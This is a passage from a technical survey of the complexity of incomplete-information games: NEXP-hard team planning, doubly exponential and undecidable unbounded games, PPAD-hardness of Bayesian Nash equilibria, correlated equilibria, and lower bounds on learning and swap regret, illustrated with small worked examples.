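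In this construction, both robots are unaware of part of the state. In a longer 2002 paper with the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove that the problem is still NEXP-hard for two robots whose combined observations always reveal the whole state. The process can no longer keep a hidden record of how the squares relate, so each robot has to repeat the bits of its square after naming a tile. The process stores one bit of each robot's square, visible only to the other robot, and penalises a robot that repeats that bit wrongly. Neither robot knows which of its own bits the process will check, so both have to repeat all of them correctly. Later work showed that even approximating the best joint plan is NEXP-hard.

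### Games without a limit on moves

The games so far in this section end after a limited number of moves. A game on a board of fixed size can instead continue until somebody wins, and the number of moves may be exponential in the size of the board or unlimited.

Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, study games in which each player sees only certain parts of the position. The problem is to decide whether a player or team has a pure strategy that always wins. A board with n true-or-false squares has 2ⁿ positions. If every player sees the whole board, a program can solve the problem in exponential time by marking the positions that are already won, then those from which a player can force a marked one, and so on.

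If Ann does not see everything, the program can replace each position with the set of positions she considers possible and solve the new game as if nothing were hidden. There are up to 2^(2ⁿ) such sets, so this takes doubly exponential time. With three squares there are 8 positions and 255 non-empty sets of positions. Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, proves that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better. He first announced the result in *Universal games of incomplete information* (1979). He also studies blindfold games, in which the opponent's moves never change the part of the position that both players see. Solving these is complete for exponential space.

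If Ann's partner Carol sees only part of what Ann sees, the running time goes up by another exponential, because the program has to keep track of sets of sets. There are more than 10⁷⁶ of these even with three squares. Reif and Peterson call a game hierarchical if the partners can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. Each further group of partners with less information than the opponent adds one exponential. Peterson, Reif and Azhar prove lower bounds that match these running times.

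If each partner sees something the other does not, as in the small game with x₁ and x₂, the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. This can happen with only three players, two partners and an opponent. The board is finite, but the partners can remember a history of any length, and the rules can force them to recite the steps of an arbitrarily long computation. *Constraint Logic* contrasts this with the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which needs an unlimited tape for such computations.

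### Which lower bounds need an assumption

The NEXP-hardness results in this section rule out polynomial-time algorithms unconditionally, because P is provably smaller than NEXP. The PSPACE-hardness results rule them out only if P and PSPACE differ, which is conjectured but not proven.

| Game | Complete for | Ruled out by proof | Ruled out if a conjecture holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, PSPACE entries | PSPACE | No general limit on speed | Polynomial time, if P ≠ PSPACE |
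| Compact, NEXP entries; two or more robots | NEXP | Polynomial time | Exponential time, if EXP ≠ NEXP |
| No move limit, everyone sees everything | EXP | Polynomial time | |
| No move limit, blindfold | Exponential space | Polynomial memory | Exponential time, if EXP is smaller than exponential space |
| No move limit, two players, hidden information | Doubly exponential time | Exponential time | |
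| No move limit, partners who each see something different | Undecidable | Any algorithm | |

The NEXP results rule out algorithms that run in time polynomial in the length of the rules. They do so without assuming P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NEXP is proved, but partly because the rules are so short compared with the tree. They do not rule out an algorithm that writes out the tree and solves it in time polynomial in the tree's size, which is exponential in the length of the rules. Ruling that out requires EXP ≠ NEXP, which is at least as strong an assumption as P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply EXP = NEXP. Nobody has proved that hiding information makes a compact game harder either, since PSPACE and NEXP could be equal.

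More precise bounds tend to need stronger assumptions. In *d-QBF with Few Existential Variables Revisited*, Grigorjew and Lampis (2026) consider quantified formulas with full information in which Ann sets only k variables and Bob sets any number. If each clause has a bounded number of literals, a known algorithm takes time on the order of 2^(2ᵏ), multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the formula. They show that this doubly exponential growth is unavoidable, even with four literals per clause, if the exponential time hypothesis holds. The NEXP results and those for games without a move limit do not rely on this hypothesis.

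## General-sum games with private types, and the cost of learning to play

A poker player wins exactly what the opponent loses, and bridge partners win and lose together. Harsanyi's competing firms are in between, since a price war hurts both. If two players have perfect recall and zero-sum payoffs, a game written out as an explicit tree can be solved in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for general payoffs, and private types make even an approximate solution hard to find.

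### Two cafés

Ann and Bob each consider opening a café in the same town. A single café would take in 6, and two would take in 2 each. Running a café costs 1 or 3. A fair coin sets each player's cost, and neither player sees the other's. Anyone who stays out gets 0.

| Own cost | Payoff if only you open | Payoff if both open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |

This is a Bayesian game. Chance draws the types, and each player then moves once without seeing the other's move. A pure strategy is a function from types to actions, so with K types and n actions a player has nᴷ pure strategies. Here each player has four: always open, open only at cost 1, open only at cost 3, and never open. At cost 1, opening is better than not opening whatever the other player does, so the only sensible strategies are to always open or to open only at cost 1. The next table gives Ann's average payoff, then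 Bob's.

| | Bob always opens | Bob opens only at cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann always opens | 0, 0 | 2, 0.5 |
| Ann opens only at cost 1 | 0.5, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The top right cell is 2 because Bob opens half the time, so Ann averages 3 when the cost is 1 and 1 when the cost is 3.

The game has three Nash equilibria. In one, Ann always opens and Bob opens only when his cost is 1. In another, they swap roles. In the third, each player opens when their cost is 1 and opens with probability 1/2 when it is 3, which gives each an expected payoff of 1.

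### Why the linear program no longer works

The linear program for zero-sum games relies on Bob's best reply being Ann's worst case. In the café game, Ann's worst case is that Bob always opens, so the most she can guarantee is 0.5, by opening only when her cost is 1. But if Bob knows that she always opens, his best reply is to stay out when his cost is 3, and she gets 2.

The algebra fails too. Let x and y be Ann's and Bob's realisation probabilities, and let P and Q be their payoff matrices. In an equilibrium, each player puts probability only on moves that do as well as any other. By linear programming duality, this holds exactly when there are vectors u and v with

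Eᵀu ≥ Py and xᵀ(Eᵀu − Py) = 0 for Ann,

Fᵀv ≥ Qᵀx and yᵀ(Fᵀv − Qᵀx) = 0 for Bob.

As in Kuhn poker, Ex = e and Fy = f are the equations for valid strategies. Adding the two products gives

eᵀu + fᵀv − xᵀ(P + Q)y = 0.

In a zero-sum game Q is −P, so the last term disappears and only linear conditions remain. Otherwise the condition contains products of Ann's unknowns and Bob's, which a linear program cannot express.

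The solutions of a linear program also form a convex set, so a blend of two solutions is another solution. A blend of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. For example, one blend of the two unequal café equilibria has Ann playing "always open" with probability 1/4 and Bob playing it with probability 3/4. Against Bob's blended strategy, Ann earns 0.5 by always opening and 0.75 by opening only at cost 1, so she would change her strategy.

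### Following a path without a map

Methods for general-sum games follow a path through candidate solutions to an equilibrium, but the path can be exponentially long. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel adapted one such method to the sequence form, so it finds an exact equilibrium of a two-player game tree without listing pure strategies.

The complexity class PPAD captures the difficulty of such searches. Its defining problem, End-of-Line, includes a short program that takes any label and returns the next and previous labels, if they exist. With eight labels, the links might be 0 → 5 → 3 and 6 → 2, plus a loop through 1, 7 and 4. Given that 0 is an end, the task is to find another end, which here could be 3, 6 or 2. With 100-bit labels, there are about 10³⁰ possible labels, and no known method is always much faster than following the path. An algorithm that can only run the program, without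 examining its code, provably needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the label length.

An answer always exists, so these problems are probably not NP-hard, because that would imply NP = coNP. PPAD-hardness is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, and it depends on the conjecture that PPAD contains problems outside P.

*The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, 2014) combines the path-following result with Chen and Deng's hardness proof for payoff tables. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player explicit tree with perfect recall is PPAD-complete, as it is for a table. The sequence form avoids writing out exponentially many strategies, and the remaining difficulty comes from the payoffs. Finding the equilibrium with the largest total payoff is NP-hard, even for a two-player table.

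With three or more players, every equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, so an algorithm has to approximate. Finding strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating is still PPAD-complete. But these strategies may be far from every actual equilibrium unless ε is so small that writing it down takes exponentially many bits. Finding strategies close to an actual equilibrium is FIXPₐ-complete, and placing that problem even in NP would settle old open questions about arithmetic.

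### Approximate equilibria and private types

In a two-player game given as a payoff table, an approximate equilibrium is easier to find than an exact one. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player has n strategies, there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes uniformly over a list of about log n / ε² strategies and neither can gain more than ε by switching. An algorithm can find one by trying every pair of such lists, which takes roughly n^(log n) steps for a fixed ε. This running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

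This method is impractical with private types because the number of strategies is nᴷ, whose logarithm is K log n. With 14 actions and 100 types, the lists at ε = 0.1 grow from about 260 entries to about 26,000, far too many lists to try. The game's description remains fairly short, since its payoffs cover only 100² × 14², or about two million, combinations of types and actions.

No method is likely to get around this. Rubinstein (2014) proves in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that, for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player Bayesian game is PPAD-complete even if each player has only 14 actions. A later version of the result needs only two actions per player.

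The proof starts from a polymatrix game, in which many players each play a small game with each of their neighbours and must use the same action against all of them. The players form two groups, with games only between groups. The members of one group become Ann's types, and the members of the other become Bob's. Each type of Ann faces an average over the types of Bob she may meet, just as a player in the original game faces all their neighbours. Two people with many types can therefore represent many players, as in Selten's version of Harsanyi's model.

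The constant is small and unspecified, as *Pure-Circuit* (2022) points out, so the theorem does not establish whether an error of, say, 0.05 is hard to achieve. The theorem also covers only equilibria in which no type can gain more than ε by deviating. In 2024, researchers did not know whether the problem was still PPAD-hard if only the average gain over a player's types had to be small.

A recent proof may close this gap. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) conjectured that it is already PPAD-hard to find strategies in which nearly all players have almost nothing to gain. An average over types can hide a few unhappy types in the same way. In a preprint dated September 2026, OpenAI claimed a proof of a quasilinear version of the conjecture, in which the translated problem is only slightly longer than the original. In *OpenAI Math Collection*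 (2026), Fortnow notes that the company's results are at different stages of verification and that some of those without a computer-checked proof could have flaws. Babichenko and colleagues had shown that if finding strategies that satisfy nearly all players takes exponential time, then the quasipolynomial method for two-player tables is essentially the best possible.

### Correlated equilibrium

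Ann and Bob can do better in the café game with a mediator, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in the 1970s. The mediator draws a pair of strategies from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player their own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying.

If the mediator tosses a coin between the two unequal equilibria, each player averages 1.25, compared with 1 when both randomise independently. Private advice can raise the average to 4/3. Suppose the mediator picks one of the three cells of the table other than "both always open", each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own strategy. If Ann is told to open always, she knows that Bob has been told to open only at cost 1, so obeying is best. If she is told to open only at cost 1, Bob is equally likely to have been told either strategy. Obeying then earns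 her (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, and opening always earns (0 + 2)/2 = 1, so she has no reason to disobey.

In a game written as a table, a correlated equilibrium is easy to find with a linear program, whatever the payoffs. The variables are the probabilities of the cells, and each way a player could deviate from a recommended strategy gives one linear inequality. The full café table has 16 cells, but with K possible costs instead of two it has 4ᴷ, which is about 10¹² for K = 20.

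### Advice that arrives one move at a time

In von Stengel and Forges's extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator still chooses a move to recommend at every information set before the game, but a player learns each recommendation only on reaching the information set it applies to.

The timing matters when players with different types want the same thing. Suppose Ann applies to Bob for a job. She is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only she knows which. She sends her application in a red or a blue envelope, and Bob decides whether to hire her. Ann gets 1 if he hires her. Bob gains 2 from a strong hire and loses 3 from a weak one. Without help Bob never hires, because a weak Ann can use whichever envelope a strong Ann would use.

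A mediator can secretly pick a winning colour with a fair coin, then tell a strong Ann this colour and a weak Ann a random one. The mediator tells Bob to hire if Ann's envelope has the winning colour. Strong applicants always succeed and weak ones succeed half the time, so a recommended hire is strong two times out of three and Bob gains 1/3 on average by hiring. A weak Ann cannot improve her odds, because she does not know the winning colour. If the mediator told Ann her whole strategy in advance, as in an ordinary correlated equilibrium, a weak Ann would know which colour a strong Ann sends and would copy it, so Bob would go back to hiring nobody.

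For two-player games with perfect recall and no chance moves, von Stengel and Forges prove that a polynomial number of linear constraints describes all the extensive-form correlated equilibria. A linear program can therefore find one that maximizes, for example, the total payoff. Unless P = NP, no such description exists for ordinary correlated equilibria, or for extensive-form correlated equilibria in games with chance moves.

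The satisfiability game, in which Ann picks a literal from her clause and Carol sets its variable, shows why chance makes the difference. The partners have the same payoff, so their best joint plan is an equilibrium, and no mediator can improve on it. If an algorithm could quickly write down a short list of constraints describing all the equilibria, a linear program would find the value of this plan and so solve satisfiability.

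The constraints that work without chance list, for each pair of information sets, the joint probabilities of the two pieces of advice, and they require all the lists to agree on how often each piece occurs. Suppose the formula has all eight clauses on x, y and z, Ann picks each literal with probability 1/3, and Carol sets each variable to true half the time. Then the following list meets these requirements for any clause and variable.

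| | Carol's value makes the literal true | Carol's value makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picks this variable's literal | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ann picks another literal | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Any two of the 24 lists agree with each other, and according to the lists the partners always win. But no single distribution over complete strategies produces all 24, and no mediator can make the partners win with probability above 7/8.

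The hardness result is about finding the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium. Finding some extensive-form correlated equilibrium takes polynomial time, even with chance moves, because polynomial-time algorithms exist for linear correlated equilibrium, a stricter notion.

### How many plays it takes to learn a game

All these results assume that the players know the rules, the odds and the payoffs. A player who has to discover them by playing faces another difficulty, even in zero-sum games.

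Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, study two players who play the same game repeatedly and see only their own information sets, moves and rewards. Let H be the number of moves each player makes in a game. Let A and B be the players' total numbers of actions, summed over information sets. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each move. For any learning method, some game of this size requires on the order of

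H(A + B) / ε²

plays before the method can reliably produce strategies within ε of optimal. If every information set must have the same number of actions, the factor H disappears from the bound.

The proof uses a game that contains a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a player has K slot machines, one of which pays slightly more often than the others. Detecting an advantage of d takes about 1/d² tries per machine, so finding the best one takes about K/d² tries in total.

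In the game, Ann chooses among K actions at her first move, and each leads to H − 1 further information sets with one action each, so A = KH. Her first choice determines a random reward, which she then receives H times. An advantage of d per move is worth Hd over the game, so to be within ε she must detect d = ε/H, which takes KH²/ε² = HA/ε² plays. When every information set has the same number of actions a, the proof uses a combination lock, in which Ann makes H choices in a row and gets a reward only at the end. There are then K = aᴴ combinations to test, and since A is at most twice aᴴ, this gives a bound of order A/ε².

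Liar's Dice with one die each has 49,140 actions in total, and each player moves at most seven times. The next table uses these counts and an error of 0.01, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | Order of plays | With the counts of Liar's Dice | Needs the information sets in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled counterfactual regret minimisation | H⁴(A + B)/ε² | 1.2 × 10¹² | Yes |
| Balanced mirror descent | H³(A + B)/ε² | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | Yes |
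| Adaptive FTRL | H²(A + B)/ε² | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | No |
| Balanced FTRL | H(A + B)/ε² | 3.4 × 10⁹ | Yes |
| Lower bound | H(A + B)/ε² | 3.4 × 10⁹ | |

Fiegel and colleagues designed the two FTRL methods (short for "follow the regularised leader"). Balanced FTRL matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It uses the shape of the tree to correct for players seeing information sets in small branches far more often than those in large ones. Adaptive FTRL estimates the shape during play, but its bound is larger by a factor of H. In experiments, these methods and two earlier ones performed about equally well, so the differences in the table reflect what can be proved about the worst case more than performance on ordinary games.

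Limit hold'em has 3.6 × 10¹³ actions after equivalent suits are merged, and a player's result can vary by 48 big blinds. Learning a game that large to within a thousandth of a big blind could take on the order of 10²³ hands, even without the factor H. Cepheus reached that accuracy in 1,579 passes over the game because it was given the rules.

### How many rounds it takes to reach equilibrium

Learning methods can also compute equilibria of general-sum games if the players know the rules and adjust their strategies round by round. Difficulty is then measured by the number of rounds. In each round, a player can work out how well every alternative would have done against the others' current strategies.

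Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps a player's regret over the whole game, usually called external regret, small. If all players have low external regret, their record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by committing to one fixed strategy beforehand instead of following the mediator. In a table with m strategies per player, about log m / ε² rounds are enough, or about 1,400 for a million strategies and ε = 0.1.

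Learning to play takes longer in game trees. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* that in some three-player trees with N nodes, players who spend polynomial time per round need about 2^√(log₂ N) rounds to bring their average regret below a certain constant. For a trillion nodes this is about 80 rounds, but as N grows it eventually exceeds every fixed power of log N.

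The proof uses the fact that T rounds of independent learning produce a blend of only T combinations of separate strategies. A blend of one combination is a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to find, and the proof shows that even a blend of many contains one. It repeats a hard two-player game many times within a single tree. The mediator draws one combination from the blend and keeps it for all the repetitions, so a player can work out which one it is by watching the others. With a million combinations, about 1,400 repetitions are enough to predict the others' moves with an average error of 0.1. A player who can predict these moves would depart from the mediator's advice if another strategy did better. The advice must therefore contain an approximate equilibrium of the hard game.

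Repetition also lets players threaten to punish each other later, which can sustain other kinds of play. A third player, the Kibitzer, prevents this by suggesting an alternative action for Ann or Bob. Either the Kibitzer or the advised player gains the difference in payoff between the suggested action and the one taken, and the other loses the same amount. Any later advantage then cancels out, so the players care only about the current repetition.

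Peng and Rubinstein (2024), in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, replace the hard table in this proof with a Bayesian game. Because approximate equilibria are much harder to find once players have private types, the bound rises to

2^((log₂ |I|)^(1 − o(1))),

where |I| is the number of information sets and o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero. This falls just short of a fixed power of |I|, and known methods need only a fixed power, so little room for improvement remains. In the new construction, the Kibitzer also picks the type for which Ann or Bob is playing badly.

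The two lower bounds rest on different assumptions. The 2023 bound assumes an exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which holds that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time. The ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability, was disproved in October 2026, but that does not obviously refute the PPAD version. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new algorithms stop being subexponential once a problem with n choices needs about n log n variables, and the PPAD hypothesis already allows for savings of that order. Peng and Rubinstein's bound avoids the question by assuming only that PPAD has no quasipolynomial algorithms.

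Neither bound covers two-player zero-sum games, since the players could solve the game in the first round and play the solution. As of 2023, researchers did not know whether similar bounds hold for two-player games with general payoffs.

### Swap regret

To reach a correlated equilibrium, players need low swap regret. Swap regret compares their results with what they would have earned under every rule for replacing one strategy with another, such as "whenever I opened only at cost 1, always open instead". Researchers long thought low swap regret was out of reach for games with private types or trees. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, and Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, independently found methods that need only polynomially many rounds for any fixed error ε,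 though the exponent grows like 1/ε.

Both methods run several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm that update and restart at different speeds, and play an even mixture of them. For a Bayesian game with n actions and K types, applying this to whole strategies takes about (K log n / ε²)^(1/ε) rounds. Peng and Rubinstein remove K from this bound by running a separate learner for each type. This works because chance fixes how often Ann has each type, whatever she plays. In a tree, a player's earlier moves affect which later information sets come up, so no similar separation is possible.

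The number of rounds still grows extremely fast as ε shrinks. With 14 actions and ε = 0.1, the method needs about 10²⁴ (264¹⁰) rounds to guarantee a swap regret of at most 0.3. With 100 types, the earlier approach would need about 10⁴⁴ rounds.

For trees, *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that a learner in a game of size m may need at least exp(c × min(m^(1/14), ε^(−1/6))) rounds, for some constant c, whatever method it uses. The bound assumes nothing about P or PPAD and holds even with unlimited computing power, because it comes from what the learner doesn't know about future rounds. It grows slowly at first. With m = 10¹⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁶, the minimum is 10, so the bound would be about 22,000 rounds if c were 1.

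Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, show that even algorithms that don't rely on learning are unlikely to find equilibria quickly in polytope games, a broader family where each player picks a point from a region bounded by linear inequalities. In these games, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium with a polynomial number of outcomes is PPAD-hard, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. For an error that shrinks only polynomially, the result depends on the conjecture of Babichenko and colleagues, because Anagnostides and colleagues do not treat OpenAI's proof as established until human experts have verified it.

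The argument starts from an imitation game. Ann wants to name a point near Bob's, and Bob wants to name a point near f(x), where x is Ann's point and f is a given map. In a Nash equilibrium both name a fixed point of f, and finding one is PPAD-hard. When a mediator recommends points to the players, each point that Ann may hear is an average of points that Bob may hear, and each of those is an average of values of f. Ann's points therefore form what the paper calls a fixed set. A fixed set need not contain a fixed point. If f rotates a square by a quarter turn, the four corners form a fixed set, but the only fixed point is the centre. The proof therefore uses several copies of f, each moving x a different small fraction of the way to f(x), and shows that any small set that is fixed for all the copies contains a nearly fixed point of f.

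Game trees are a special case of these games, but the hardness proof does not cover them. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find an ordinary correlated equilibrium of an explicit tree when ε may be very small.
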